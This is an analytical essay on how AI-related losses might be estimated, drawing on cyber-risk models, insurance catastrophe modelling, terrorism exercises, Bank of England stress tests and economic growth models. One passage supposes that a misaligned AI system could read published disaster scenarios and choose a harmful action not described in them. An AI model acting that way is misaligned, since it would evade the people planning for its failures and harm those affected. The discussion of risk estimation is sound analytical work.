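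Other simplifications push the estimates upwards. SaferAI left out new defences, reasoning that attackers usually adopt AI faster than defenders, and assumed that criminals could bypass any safeguards in the AI models they used. Because there are errors in both directions, the models don't give a clear upper or lower bound on the damage, even for the nine scenarios.

The benchmarks also become less useful as AI systems improve. Anthropic's best model solved about 20% of Cybench in February 2025 and about 60% by that autumn. Once an AI system solves the hardest task, the indicator can't rise, so SaferAI's models would assign the same risk to that system and to a far more capable successor. To switch to a harder benchmark, SaferAI would have to ask the experts every question again. The estimates labelled "state of the art" describe the AI of autumn 2025 and were out of date within months.

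### Comparing the models with recorded flaws and attacks

The number of new software flaws recorded each year could be one check on the models. Murray and colleagues cite more than 30,000 in one year, half of them rated high or critical in severity. If AI helps attackers find flaws, the number should rise as AI improves.

Even a sharp rise in recorded flaws would be weak evidence, though. Defenders often find these flaws first and can then repair them. The flaws may still help criminals, who study the repairs. British authorities cited by Murray and colleagues report that attack code is usually available within a week of an important repair, while about a tenth of devices may remain unprotected after four months. But the count doesn't measure how many companies criminals attacked through each flaw or how much money was lost, which are the quantities SaferAI estimated. Vulnerability databases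 also don't usually record whether AI was involved.

Longer trends are hard to interpret for a similar reason. An industry group counted four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020. ChatGPT was released halfway through that period, so AI can't be the only cause. Estimates of AI's effect that use a fixed baseline from older data would include growth that might have happened anyway.

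Individual cases suggest that some of the estimates were too low. Jackson, Raman and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. That is about five years' worth of attacks at SaferAI's baseline of three or four technically successful attacks per person per year. Cases like this become known because they are extreme, and stealing data is easier than also locking a company's computers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the average criminal. But it shows that at least one person with little skill could attack far more often with AI, which makes it harder to believe that the number of attempts is never the main driver.

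The espionage result looks the weakest. SaferAI's simulated experts predicted that the AI of autumn 2025 would slightly hinder a top state agency. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against technology companies and government agencies. The group may have been less skilled than the agency in the scenario, and nobody outside the group knows whether it would have stolen as much without AI. But it is unlikely to have given AI most of the work if it found the tools a hindrance.

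## Insurance catastrophe models and events nobody has imagined

SaferAI could start from counts of real cyberattacks. An insurer of houses on a hurricane coast has less evidence to work from, because the storm that could bankrupt it may not have struck in living memory. Insurers therefore simulate storms, and they have since used similar models for terrorism, for which there is hardly any record.

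### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model has four parts. The hazard is a catalogue of simulated storms, often tens of thousands, each with a path, wind speeds and an estimated frequency. The exposure is a list of the insured buildings and their locations, construction and value. Vulnerability curves give the share of a building's value that a given wind speed would destroy. The last part calculates the insurer's loss by applying the terms of each policy, such as deductibles.

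Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses worth €200,000 each, and only three kinds of storm can hit them.

| Storm | Average frequency | Value destroyed | Loss | Average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Once in 10 years | 1% | €2 million | €0.2 million |
| Strong | Once in 50 years | 10% | €20 million | €0.4 million |
| Extreme | Once in 250 years | 50% | €100 million | €0.4 million |

The average annual loss is €1 million, or €1,000 per house, which the insurer would use as its starting point for premiums. It also needs to know the chance that a storm will cause more than a given loss. Storms that cost more than €10 million occur at a combined rate of 0.024 a year, so the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.024), or about 2.4%. Repeating this calculation for every loss amount gives an exceedance curve, which the insurer uses to decide how much capital to hold. To have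 a 99.5% chance of paying the year's claims, this insurer needs €22 million, which would cover a strong storm and a weak one in the same year, but the extreme storm would still ruin it.

Each simulated storm hits all the houses at once, so the model accounts for the dependence between their losses. Because its parts draw on different evidence, the model can also estimate the damage from a storm that has never happened. Engineers can learn from ordinary gales how roofs fail, and meteorologists can work out which storms are physically possible.

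Catastrophe models existed before Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992, but few insurers relied on them. Many based their estimates on claims from recent decades, when few strong hurricanes hit southern Florida and developers built many houses there. Within hours of landfall, the modelling firm AIR estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, which many insurers found hard to believe. The final figure was about $15 billion, and several insurers failed. The models then became standard, insurers collected much better data on the buildings they covered, and Florida set up a commission to review the models.

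Catastrophe models still left out some causes of loss. Many early loss estimates for Hurricane Katrina in 2005 were too low, partly because the levees around New Orleans failed and the city flooded.

### A radiological bomb in Atlanta

The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that insurers generally stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001 because they considered the possible losses too high for the premiums they charged. Congress responded in 2002 with the federal guarantee that RAND later analysed. An insurer now pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The government pays 80% of losses above that, and the insurer pays the rest.

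The Treasury had too few past claims to estimate what this promise might cost, so each year since 2017 it has described an imaginary attack and asked insurers to calculate their losses from it. In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The Treasury specified the size of the bomb, the wind and the area of contamination. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and the cost of treating injured workers under the policies they had in force.

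The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) gives the results. Insured losses came to about $10.1 billion, of which the government would pay about $4.5 billion. Nearly all of that $4.5 billion would go to captives, insurers that companies own and use to insure themselves. Captives collect little in premiums, so their deductibles are low. Larger ordinary insurers would lose $3.6 billion but receive nothing, because none would exceed its deductible. The Treasury would later recover 140% of its payments through surcharges on all commercial policyholders.

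The exercise was a stress test, since nobody had to estimate the probability of the attack, and it was a fairly good one for finding out who would pay. But its loss figures are less complete than they look, because the Treasury excused small insurers and left out liability claims. It left out liability because it is hard to predict whom victims would sue. Liability made up 12% of insured losses from the 2001 attacks, but it could easily be the largest part in an AI disaster, since victims would probably sue the model's developer, the company using it, or both.

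An AI version would also be harder to write. Physicists know how caesium dust travels, and insurers know which offices are downwind. The harm from a faulty AI model would depend on who uses it rather than where they are, and few insurers know which of their customers use it.

### Writing disasters and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), by a political scientist and three Harvard students, proposes turning the Atlanta exercise into a regular process for AI and adding the missing probabilities. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. An event can move from unimagined to imagined, and from either to observed, but never back. The process is meant to move events out of the unimagined group before they happen.

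One team writes a detailed story of a disaster, including who does what and when someone could have prevented it. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The organisers combine these estimates with the record of real events, publish the result and commission another story.

The underlying formula is common in insurance. Total losses over a period *t* are

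X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events and each Z is the loss from one of them. The events arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, which makes N(t) a Poisson process, and the sum is called a compound Poisson process. If the average loss per event is ξ, the average annual loss is λξ. The variance of annual losses is λ(σ² + ξ²), where σ² is the variance of a single loss. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average loss is finite, which isn't guaranteed if losses are extremely fat-tailed.

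The figures below describe an invented world with three kinds of AI loss.

| Event | Status | True frequency | Loss | Average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a client costly advice | Observed | Twice a year | €5 million | €10 million |
| A faulty update to a popular model halts thousands of firms | Imagined | Once in 20 years | €1 billion | €50 million |
| Something nobody has described | Unimagined | Once in 50 years | €5 billion | €100 million |

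The true average is €160 million a year. An analyst who uses only past claims would estimate €10 million, and there is an even chance that ten years of claims would include neither of the larger events. Somebody who hasn't studied the faulty update may still have a vague idea of it. Carpenter and colleagues represent this with π, the share of an imagined risk that an analyst includes without having studied it. If π is 0.2, the analyst's estimate rises to €20 million. If the underwriters price the story correctly, the estimate is €60 million.

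The update also raises the standard deviation of annual losses from about €7 million to about €224 million. An insurer that left out the update would hold far too little capital.

Even the better estimate of annual losses is €100 million too low because it omits the event nobody has described. Suppose somebody thinks of that event in the next round, and the underwriters estimate that it would cause a €4 billion loss once in 100 years. Their figure is too low, but it raises the estimate of annual losses by €40 million, from €60 million to €100 million.

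### When speculation gives a better estimate

Carpenter and colleagues calculate that an analyst who doesn't speculate underestimates each imagined risk by (1 − π)λξ, which is €40 million for the faulty update. Speculating is most valuable early on, and where people would otherwise be slow to notice new dangers.

However, λ and ξ in this formula are the underwriters' own estimates, so the formula measures how far the other analyst is from the underwriters. This equals the distance from the truth only if the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these average zero, so the errors widen the range without shifting its centre.

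If the underwriters are consistently wrong, their estimate is closer to the truth than the other analyst's only when it lies between π and 2 − π times the true value. For the faulty update, that means between €10 million and €90 million. Underwriters who exaggerated the risk threefold would say €150 million, and would be further from the truth about that event than somebody who had barely thought about it. (Their total would then be €160 million, which happens to be exactly right, but only because the exaggeration cancels out the event they missed.)

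An overestimate may still be the better mistake. Holding too much capital is expensive, but holding too little can leave victims unpaid.

Detailed scenarios may lead people to exaggerate a risk, because detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. In a 1983 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more probable than a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause. In 1993, Eric Johnson and colleagues found that people would pay more for flight insurance covering death from terrorism than for flight insurance covering death from any cause. Underwriters have more practice at judging risks than the participants did, but they would have no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

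The proposal's main protection is separating the writers from the underwriters. Writers try to make the disaster convincing, while underwriters can read the story sceptically and decide that it would almost never happen. This seems sensible, but it doesn't remove the story's effect, since the underwriters still have to read it. If a frightening account raises their estimates of both frequency and loss, the errors multiply. Suppose half of them put the faulty update at 2% a year and €0.4 billion, and half at 8% and €1.6 billion. The average frequency of 5% and average loss of €1 billion are both correct, but the average of their expected annual losses is €68 million instead of €50 million. Averaging the frequencies and losses separately before multiplying would fix that particular problem.

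The organisers could measure the effect of vividness directly by giving one group of underwriters a full story and another a two-line summary. Nobody seems to have applied this test, or any other part of the process, to AI.

It is also unclear which events' frequency the underwriters should estimate. A bomb on one street corner at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday is extremely unlikely, so they would have to consider a wider class, such as radiological attacks on American cities. Carpenter and colleagues average the estimates for stories in the same category, then add the category averages together. If two stories each imply an average annual loss of €100 million, the total is €100 million if they are versions of the same danger and €200 million if they are separate dangers. Somebody has to decide which stories belong in the same category, and that decision could affect the total more than any single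 estimate.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The formula treats events as unrelated, but real attacks may come in bursts after somebody discovers a new technique. A misaligned AI system might read the published stories and choose a harmful action that isn't in them, so the researchers suggest keeping some private. Analysts who have imagined many disasters may also become too confident that they have covered everything.

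### Estimating the chance of something new

The estimate that Carpenter and colleagues produce gives no weight to events that remain unimagined, which they treat as a remainder outside the model.

Their rule is to continue as long as another round is worth more than it costs. That depends on what they would find in it, which is hard to know in advance. A statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953 could help. It estimates the chance that the next case in a series will be of a kind not seen before, which is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of cases. If an insurer has 200 AI claims and 12 causes appear only once each, about 6% of new claims should have a cause that isn't on its list.

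The same calculation works on stories written by separate teams. If 30 out of 100 stories each describe a danger that appears in no other story, the next story has about a 30% chance of describing a new danger, so it is probably too early to stop writing them. If only 2 do, the teams are mostly repeating each other.

This check is easy to run, but it can only show that the teams have run out of ideas, and ten teams with similar training might do so while missing the same events. The method also doesn't estimate how bad the missing events would be, and when applied to claims, it assumes that next year's will resemble this year's. Insurers therefore still have to set a reserve for unimagined events mostly by judgment, though they can at least state it as a separate amount.

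### One model and many policyholders

Insurance works best when losses are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing €1 million in a year because of an AI failure, so the average annual loss is €10 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer could expect to pay out over about €20 million in fewer than one year in 200. If all 1,000 firms use the same model and it fails for everyone once in 100 years, the average is still €10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 of those years and €1 billion in the other.

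A catastrophe model could treat the failure of a widely used AI model like a hurricane, with the firms that use the AI model in place of houses. The insurer would need a list of which customers use which AI models and for what. It would also need something like a vulnerability curve, showing how much a firm loses when its AI model is unavailable for a day or gives wrong answers for a week. Insurers could start collecting data for both now without predicting any catastrophe. The frequency of failure would be harder to estimate, because a new version may fail in different ways from the old one.

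Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that the lack of past losses is less of an obstacle than people think, because every new risk lacks a record at first, insurers can test live AI systems cheaply, and they already know what lawsuits cost. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, considers the speed of change a more serious problem. He also wants insurers to do exercises like the Atlanta one, since insurers can work with a danger once somebody has described it.

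Trout's main historical evidence comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, while the government's Reactor Safety Study put it at one in 20,000. Trout says the insurers' figure was within the right order of magnitude and the government's was not. But the government's figure was for core meltdowns. At one in 400, the world would have had about 50 meltdown accidents by now, and it has had three major ones. The insurers may have been right about a broader class of incidents, but the government's estimate was closer for meltdowns. The example gives little reason to think that insurers are especially good at pricing disasters they haven't seen.

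### How insurers treated AI in 2025 and 2026

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents firms in the London insurance market, came closest to collecting prices for imagined AI losses. In 2025 it wrote 65 scenarios and asked its members how plausible each one was and how much of a typical policy's limit it would use. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, and only four scenarios had enough responses to analyse.

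Wrong professional advice from AI received the highest overall score, 10.7 out of 25. Respondents considered business interruption from an AI malfunction more plausible but less costly, and it scored 9.8. Many found the questions difficult because they had no claims data and often didn't know whether their customers used AI. Carpenter and colleagues would ask these people for probabilities, which the survey suggests would be rough.

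The scores also apply to only one policy at a time. More than a third of respondents thought an AI malfunction might cost about 15% of a typical policy's limit, which helped give that scenario a "minor" rating for size. If 5,000 firms with limits of €2 million each lost 15% on the same day, insurers would owe €1.5 billion. Lloyd's could add up such losses using its existing *Realistic Disaster Scenarios*, which include compulsory events for which every syndicate (an underwriting group in the market) must report an estimated loss. An outage of one named AI model would suit that format well.

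In the United States, many insurers have prepared to avoid the risk altogether. Most older business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses that nobody priced, known as "silent AI". In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" such systems (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers all asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage, and regulators approved more than 80% of such requests (PYMNTS, *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*). By September 2026, more than 60 insurers had filed for AI exclusions that year (CSIS, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, 2026).

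Although insurers are allowed to exclude AI, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported the same month that most policies still didn't address it. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). This is plausible because AI has helped write so many contracts, designs and emails.

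Some insurers sell AI cover. CSIS reports that Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and that the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven products in June 2026. But specialist policies have limits of only $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay (Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

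An insurer may exclude a risk because it expects large losses, because it can't estimate them, or because they could all arrive at once. The exclusion alone doesn't show which reason applies, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast of disaster. The London underwriters were only modestly worried about the scenarios they rated. CSIS thinks no insurer has yet credibly priced the failure of a widely shared model, and it recommends that Congress prepare a federal guarantee for such losses. With a guarantee, Congress could also require an annual exercise like the Treasury's to show who would pay for the losses, even if nobody could agree on how likely they were.

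## Bank stress tests and the Bank of England's AI scenarios

Bank supervisors have run exercises like the one in Atlanta since the financial crisis, and they have more power to act on the results. In early 2009 investors didn't know which American banks could survive, so regulators tested the 19 largest against the same hypothetical recession. They found that ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. Regulators in Britain and the EU now test their large banks regularly.

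### Working out whether a bank survives

The regulator writes a severe but plausible scenario, with figures for variables such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates over several years. Each bank calculates what it would lose on its loans and investments and what it would still earn. The regulator checks the calculations and compares the bank's remaining capital with a minimum. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that the bank doesn't have to pay back, so capital absorbs losses before depositors do.

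Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets, funded by £93 billion of deposits and other debt and £7 billion of capital. Regulators measure capital against risk-weighted assets, which count safer assets at less than their full value. The figures below are invented and in billions of pounds.

| Asset | Value | Risk weight | Risk-weighted value | Share lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 60 | 30% | 18 | 1% | 0.6 |
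| Business loans | 30 | 100% | 30 | 8% | 2.4 |
| Government bonds | 10 | 0% | 0 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | | 48 | | 3.5 |

The bank starts with a capital ratio of 7/48, or 14.6%. It loses £3.5 billion in the scenario but earns £1 billion, so its capital falls to £4.5 billion, or 9.4%. If the minimum is 7%, it passes. (In a real test the risk weights would also rise as borrowers got into trouble, which would lower the ratio further.)

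Analysts can also run the calculation backwards, in a reverse stress test. With everything else unchanged, this bank falls below 7% once it loses more than 11.8% of its business loans. Someone who doubts the 8% in the table can then ask whether a loss of 12% is believable.

A stress test doesn't require a probability, because the result is the same whether the recession in the scenario has a 1% or 5% chance of happening. Likelihood still matters when the regulator decides how severe to make the scenario. Every bank would fail if house prices fell by 90%, but no regulator would demand enough capital to prevent that, because such a fall is so unlikely.

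Stress test results can affect how much capital banks must hold. In December 2025 the Bank of England announced the first cut in capital requirements since the 2008 crisis, after tests showed that banks could withstand a severe downturn, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. In November 2026 it kept its benchmark for major banks at 13%, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

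Stress testing depends on a common measure. Losses on bad mortgages and falling bonds are both measured in pounds, so they can be added together and compared with a bank's capital. It also depends on a regulator's legal power to demand a bank's data and stop it paying dividends until it has enough capital. A voluntary test would probably attract mostly banks that expected to pass.

A common measure can still miss an important risk. The EU's July 2011 stress test measured banks' capital, and the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed it comfortably. Dexia needed a government rescue that October because it had trouble renewing its short-term borrowing.

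### Parliament's request and the Bank's reply

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), British MPs on the Treasury Committee accused regulators of a "wait and see" approach. They urged regulators to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that automated systems set off.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in April but agreed that such tests were useful. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) said the Bank was analysing a range of scenarios for AI investment and adoption, and working to add AI to its tests of how firms cope with cyberattacks and breakdowns.

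The Bank was also studying herding, in which many traders react to the same news in the same way. If AI agents at fifty funds all respond to falling prices by selling, they push prices down further. In Project Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, plan to watch AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. The simulation could show which instructions or shared models make herding worse. It would be weaker evidence about real markets, where trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for research, coding and surveillance.

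By the end of June, Breeden sounded more worried. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Portugal, Breeden (2026) admitted that the spring's advances in AI had surprised the Bank and warned of more surprises. She also said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, read this as a possible shift from years of insistence that existing rules were enough.

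### A crash in AI shares

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes a scenario in which investors decide AI will be less productive and profitable than they had hoped. American share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, the extra interest companies pay for their risk of default rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. About half of that fall comes from more expensive credit and 36% from lower share prices.

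Bank of England staff concluded that the damage fell within what the 2024 and 2025 stress tests had covered, which British banks had withstood. But the staff assumed that the markets for American and British government bonds kept working, and acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious otherwise.

The July report also leaves the labour market to later work. In March, Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) had reported that the Bank planned to explore an AI shock with heavy job losses, and might add the resulting loan defaults to its bank stress tests.

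This gap is significant because AI could change who loses their jobs. Recessions often hit low-paid workers hardest, and many of them rent. If AI displaced well-paid office workers instead, more of the unemployed would have large mortgages. If this raised the example bank's mortgage losses from 1% to 3%, its capital would fall by another £1.2 billion, to 6.9% of risk-weighted assets, and it would fail the test even if the overall unemployment rate stayed the same.

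### What the autumn falls can confirm

AI shares fell sharply that autumn. In one week in November, companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value before prices partly recovered, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

The Bank's 45% figure applies to the whole American market, so the broader S&P 500 is a better comparison. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) showed the index at 7,573 on 3 November, and the same outlet showed it at 7,183 on 26 November, a fall of about 5%. A 45% fall from the higher figure would take it to about 4,165.

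A steady fall of 45% over six quarters is about 3.3% a month, so over those 23 days shares fell at about twice the scenario's average pace. But after only three weeks, it was too early to tell whether this was the start of such a crash or just a bad month.

The episode does support one part of the Bank's account. The July report warned that hedge funds had borrowed heavily to buy shares and had concentrated more of their positions in sectors such as chips, which could amplify a fall. The November issue of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that such weaknesses had amplified some market moves. According to Morningstar, hedge funds cutting their borrowing were part of the reason. The warning is more convincing than an explanation written afterwards because the Bank published it before the episode.

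The November report also found that spillovers between markets were limited and that the British financial system had been resilient. This is much weaker evidence that banks would survive the full scenario. If the effect on GDP is proportional to the size of the fall, a 5% fall in American shares would take only about 0.1 percentage points off British GDP through share prices. Few people would have expected a bank to fail after such a small shock, although a failure would have been strong evidence against the tests.

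The same crash could also do more damage a year later. Morningstar reports the Bank's estimate that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 amount, and that their total debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. As lenders take on more of the risk, evidence from 2026 will become a less reliable guide to the effects of a fall in AI shares.

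### Three scenarios for AI-enabled cyberattacks

The July report's "three indicative scenarios" are about cyberattacks and have no market component. They differ in how fast AI's hacking abilities improve, how soon criminals and hostile states get hold of them, and how quickly firms repair their software.

In the best case, AI's offensive abilities improve and spread slowly enough for defenders to stay ahead, and the backlog of unrepaired flaws remains stable. In the middle case, large banks protect themselves well, but an attack on a shared supplier or a telecoms company disrupts several at once. In the worst case, attackers quickly get much stronger AI, the backlog grows sharply, and disruption could spread through payments and trading.

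Firms have to repair software far more often in all three scenarios. The report mentions that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its usual number. Each repair can break something, so a bank could suffer more outages even if no attacker got into its systems.

The three factors mostly improve or worsen together, so the scenarios leave out some useful combinations. For example, none pairs very rapid AI progress with very quick repairs. A bank deciding how much to spend on faster repairs would want to know whether they'd be enough if AI progressed very rapidly.

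By November the best case already looked less likely, because two of its three conditions had become harder to meet, though defenders could still keep up. The Bank reported that month that AI agents and models whose weights anyone can download had become more capable. Morningstar quotes the Bank's warning that downloadable models can make advanced AI "more readily available and useful to malicious actors".

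The Bank of England's AI scenarios are exploratory. They don't specify how long an outage lasts or how many payments fail, so a bank can't pass or fail them. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank will include advanced AI in its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience. The Bank also planned an exercise for December 2026 on how financial authorities would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once.

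A test of AI-enabled cyber attacks needs a measure other than capital. In its 2022 cyber test, the Bank of England asked whether firms could still complete payments by the end of the day they were due. A similar deadline would work here, because late wages affect a customer in the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the malicious software.

### Testing the shocks that regulators already know

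Critics of stress tests often object that authorities keep testing familiar shocks. The Bank's market scenario is open to this objection because staff translated an AI crash into share prices, interest rates and GDP, the same variables the earlier tests used, before comparing it with those tests. The comparison therefore leaves out anything new about AI that those variables don't capture, such as which households lose their jobs.

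It is also unclear how much of the risk from AI-driven trading is new. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion among banks, technology companies and academics in which some members asked whether its risks differ from those of the automated trading that markets have had for years. Others pointed to the scale of AI-driven trading, and said that an AI model may respond differently to the same situation twice. If the risks are not different, testing a familiar kind of crash is reasonable.

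Defenders of the Bank can reply that exploratory exercises are meant to widen the range of outcomes considered. Breeden's April letter describes the scenario analysis as a way to ensure that the Bank's stress testing covers many plausible outcomes. The Bank also runs system-wide exercises, which examine how banks, funds and insurers affect each other. A fund may plan to survive by selling bonds to banks that are also planning to sell, and no test of a single firm would reveal the conflict.

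This is a good reply in principle, but the widening has tended to follow surprises. The Bank launched its first system-wide exercise in 2023, the year after forced sales by British pension funds caused turmoil in the government bond market. The second, on private lending and investment, includes a fall in AI valuations. But Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that concerns about AI have widened since that exercise began, and it won't finish until 2027. AI was one option for the next exercise, but nothing had been decided in October. At that pace, an exercise could be partly out of date before its results come out.

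### Stress testing an AI developer

A stress test of an AI developer could measure time instead of capital. Suppose a thief starts copying a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and needs six hours to finish. The company notices after one hour, takes three more to reach somebody with the authority to cut the connection, and cuts it half an hour later, with an hour and a half to spare. If the theft happens at night and reaching that person takes six hours, the company cuts the connection an hour and a half too late.

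A regulator could set the scenario, require a minimum margin and run the drill without warning. Capital can cover a loss on a mortgage or a bond, but the margin applies to only one danger. Spare time in stopping a thief does not prevent a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon. The regulator would therefore need a separate measure for each danger and would have to update each one as AI got faster.

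A useful second measure could be whether a developer would still be able to pay for security and monitoring a year after its revenue halved and investors stopped lending. An ordinary cash-flow calculation could answer this. The measure matters because managers who are short of cash may be tempted to cut spending on safety before spending on sales.

The Treasury Committee also asked the government to designate major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" to the financial system by the end of 2026. This would partly help, because designated companies have to test whether they could keep serving banks through severe but plausible disruption. According to Breeden's letter, the government hadn't designated any by April.

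Those tests would cover whether an AI service stays available, but keeping it available can conflict with making it safe. Some consortium members worried that a kill switch for a misbehaving system might also stop payments. A developer that shut down a dangerous model within minutes would do well in a safety drill, but could fail the availability test if banks had no replacement.

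## Economic models from climate costs to AI automation

A bank stress test starts from a specified crash scenario, whereas climate economists have tried to calculate the danger from the economic activity that causes it. The best-known result is DICE, an integrated assessment model that William Nordhaus began developing around 1990. The models that pair the SSPs with concentration pathways are of the same type, but DICE also estimates the monetary cost of warming.

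### How DICE links output and warming

DICE models the world as one economy producing a single good, which people either consume or invest. Production releases greenhouse gases, the gases warm the planet, and warming destroys part of later output. Society can pay to cut emissions, which lowers consumption now and raises it later. A computer searches for the levels of investment and emissions reduction that give people the most wellbeing over time, with future wellbeing discounted.

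Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, give output as

Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) × A K^0.3 L^0.7

where A is productivity, K is capital and L is labour. Λ is the share of output that goes on cutting emissions. Eliminating all emissions in 2020 would have cost about 11% of output, but halving them would have cost only 1.8%, because the cheapest cuts come first. Ω is the share that warming destroys, and the formula for it is the damage function:

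Ω = 0.003467 × T²

T is the warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius. The loss is 3.1% of output at 3°C and 12.5% at 6°C.

### How much of the damage function is assumed

The 3.1% combines 1.6 percentage points from published studies of climate damage, 1 from a study of tipping points, and 0.5 that Barrage and Nordhaus added by judgment for effects that nobody has reliably measured. They attach a "warning label" to using the formula for large temperature increases because they calibrated it only for warming of 1 to 4°C.

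Squaring the temperature is also a choice. Under the squared formula, warming doesn't destroy all output until 17°C. If damage rose with the fourth power instead, the loss could still be 3.1% at 3°C, but it would be 50% at 6°C. At 1.5°C, the squared formula gives a loss of 0.8% and the fourth-power formula gives 0.2%, a gap that would be hard to detect in economic data.

The MIT economist Robert Pindyck thinks this makes such models close to useless for policy. His *Climate Change Policy* (2013) argues that the damage functions have no basis in theory or data, and that modellers can choose inputs that give almost any result they like. He adds that the models provide no information about catastrophes, which he considers the main reason to cut emissions.

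His best example is the discount rate. Nordhaus once used 5.5% a year, based on market data, while the British economist Nicholas Stern used a far lower rate on ethical grounds. Damage of $1 trillion 100 years from now is worth $4.7 billion today at 5.5%, but $138 billion at 2%. Differences like this help explain why Nordhaus estimated the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide at about $20 and Stern at over $200.

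Analysts often respond to uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation. Pindyck (2017) argues in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that this "would buy us nothing" when the underlying relationship is unknown. That seems right about the shape of the damage function, since randomly varying the coefficient of 0.003467 would leave the exponent at 2 even if the true exponent were 4.

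A government that sets a carbon tax has to assume something about climate damage, even if it never writes down a formula. Comparing several formulas is a modest improvement on relying on one. Climate Interactive's *Economic Damage Function* (2023) describes a simulator that lets users switch between rival formulas and compare the losses for warming up to 5°C, so they can see how much of a result depends on the choice of formula.

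### GATE, a model of AI and growth

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, released *GATE*, an integrated assessment model of AI automation, in March 2025. In the model, investment pays for computing power, which makes AI more capable. More capable AI then does more of the world's work, and the extra output pays for more investment.

*GATE* (2025) measures computing power as "effective compute", the number of operations the world's chips can do multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Better software improves every existing chip, whereas hardware advances only benefit new ones. Expanding the stock of chips quickly is expensive because factories take about two years to build.

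The share of tasks that AI can do depends on the compute behind the largest AI system. It starts at about 10%, stays there until compute reaches roughly 10^30.5 operations, and hits 100% at 10^36.5. In between, each tenfold increase in compute automates about another 15% of tasks. Running a system for longer can partly make up for less training. The number of "digital workers" on an automated task is then

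computing power devoted to the task ÷ computing power needed to match one person

Output depends on total labour, human and digital, and on ordinary capital:

output = A × labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

Tasks depend on each other, so total labour isn't a simple sum of the work done on each. A hospital with unlimited AI for reading scans still needs surgeons. If X is the amount of work done on a task, total labour is the average of X^ρ over all tasks, raised to the power 1/ρ, with ρ set at −0.65. Because ρ is negative, a shortage of work on one task limits total labour even when work on other tasks is plentiful, which economists call a Baumol effect.

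To see how strong this brake is, suppose AI labour is unlimited on every automated task and capital stays fixed. Output would then be the following multiple of its level without automation:

| Tasks automated | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers can't move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 |

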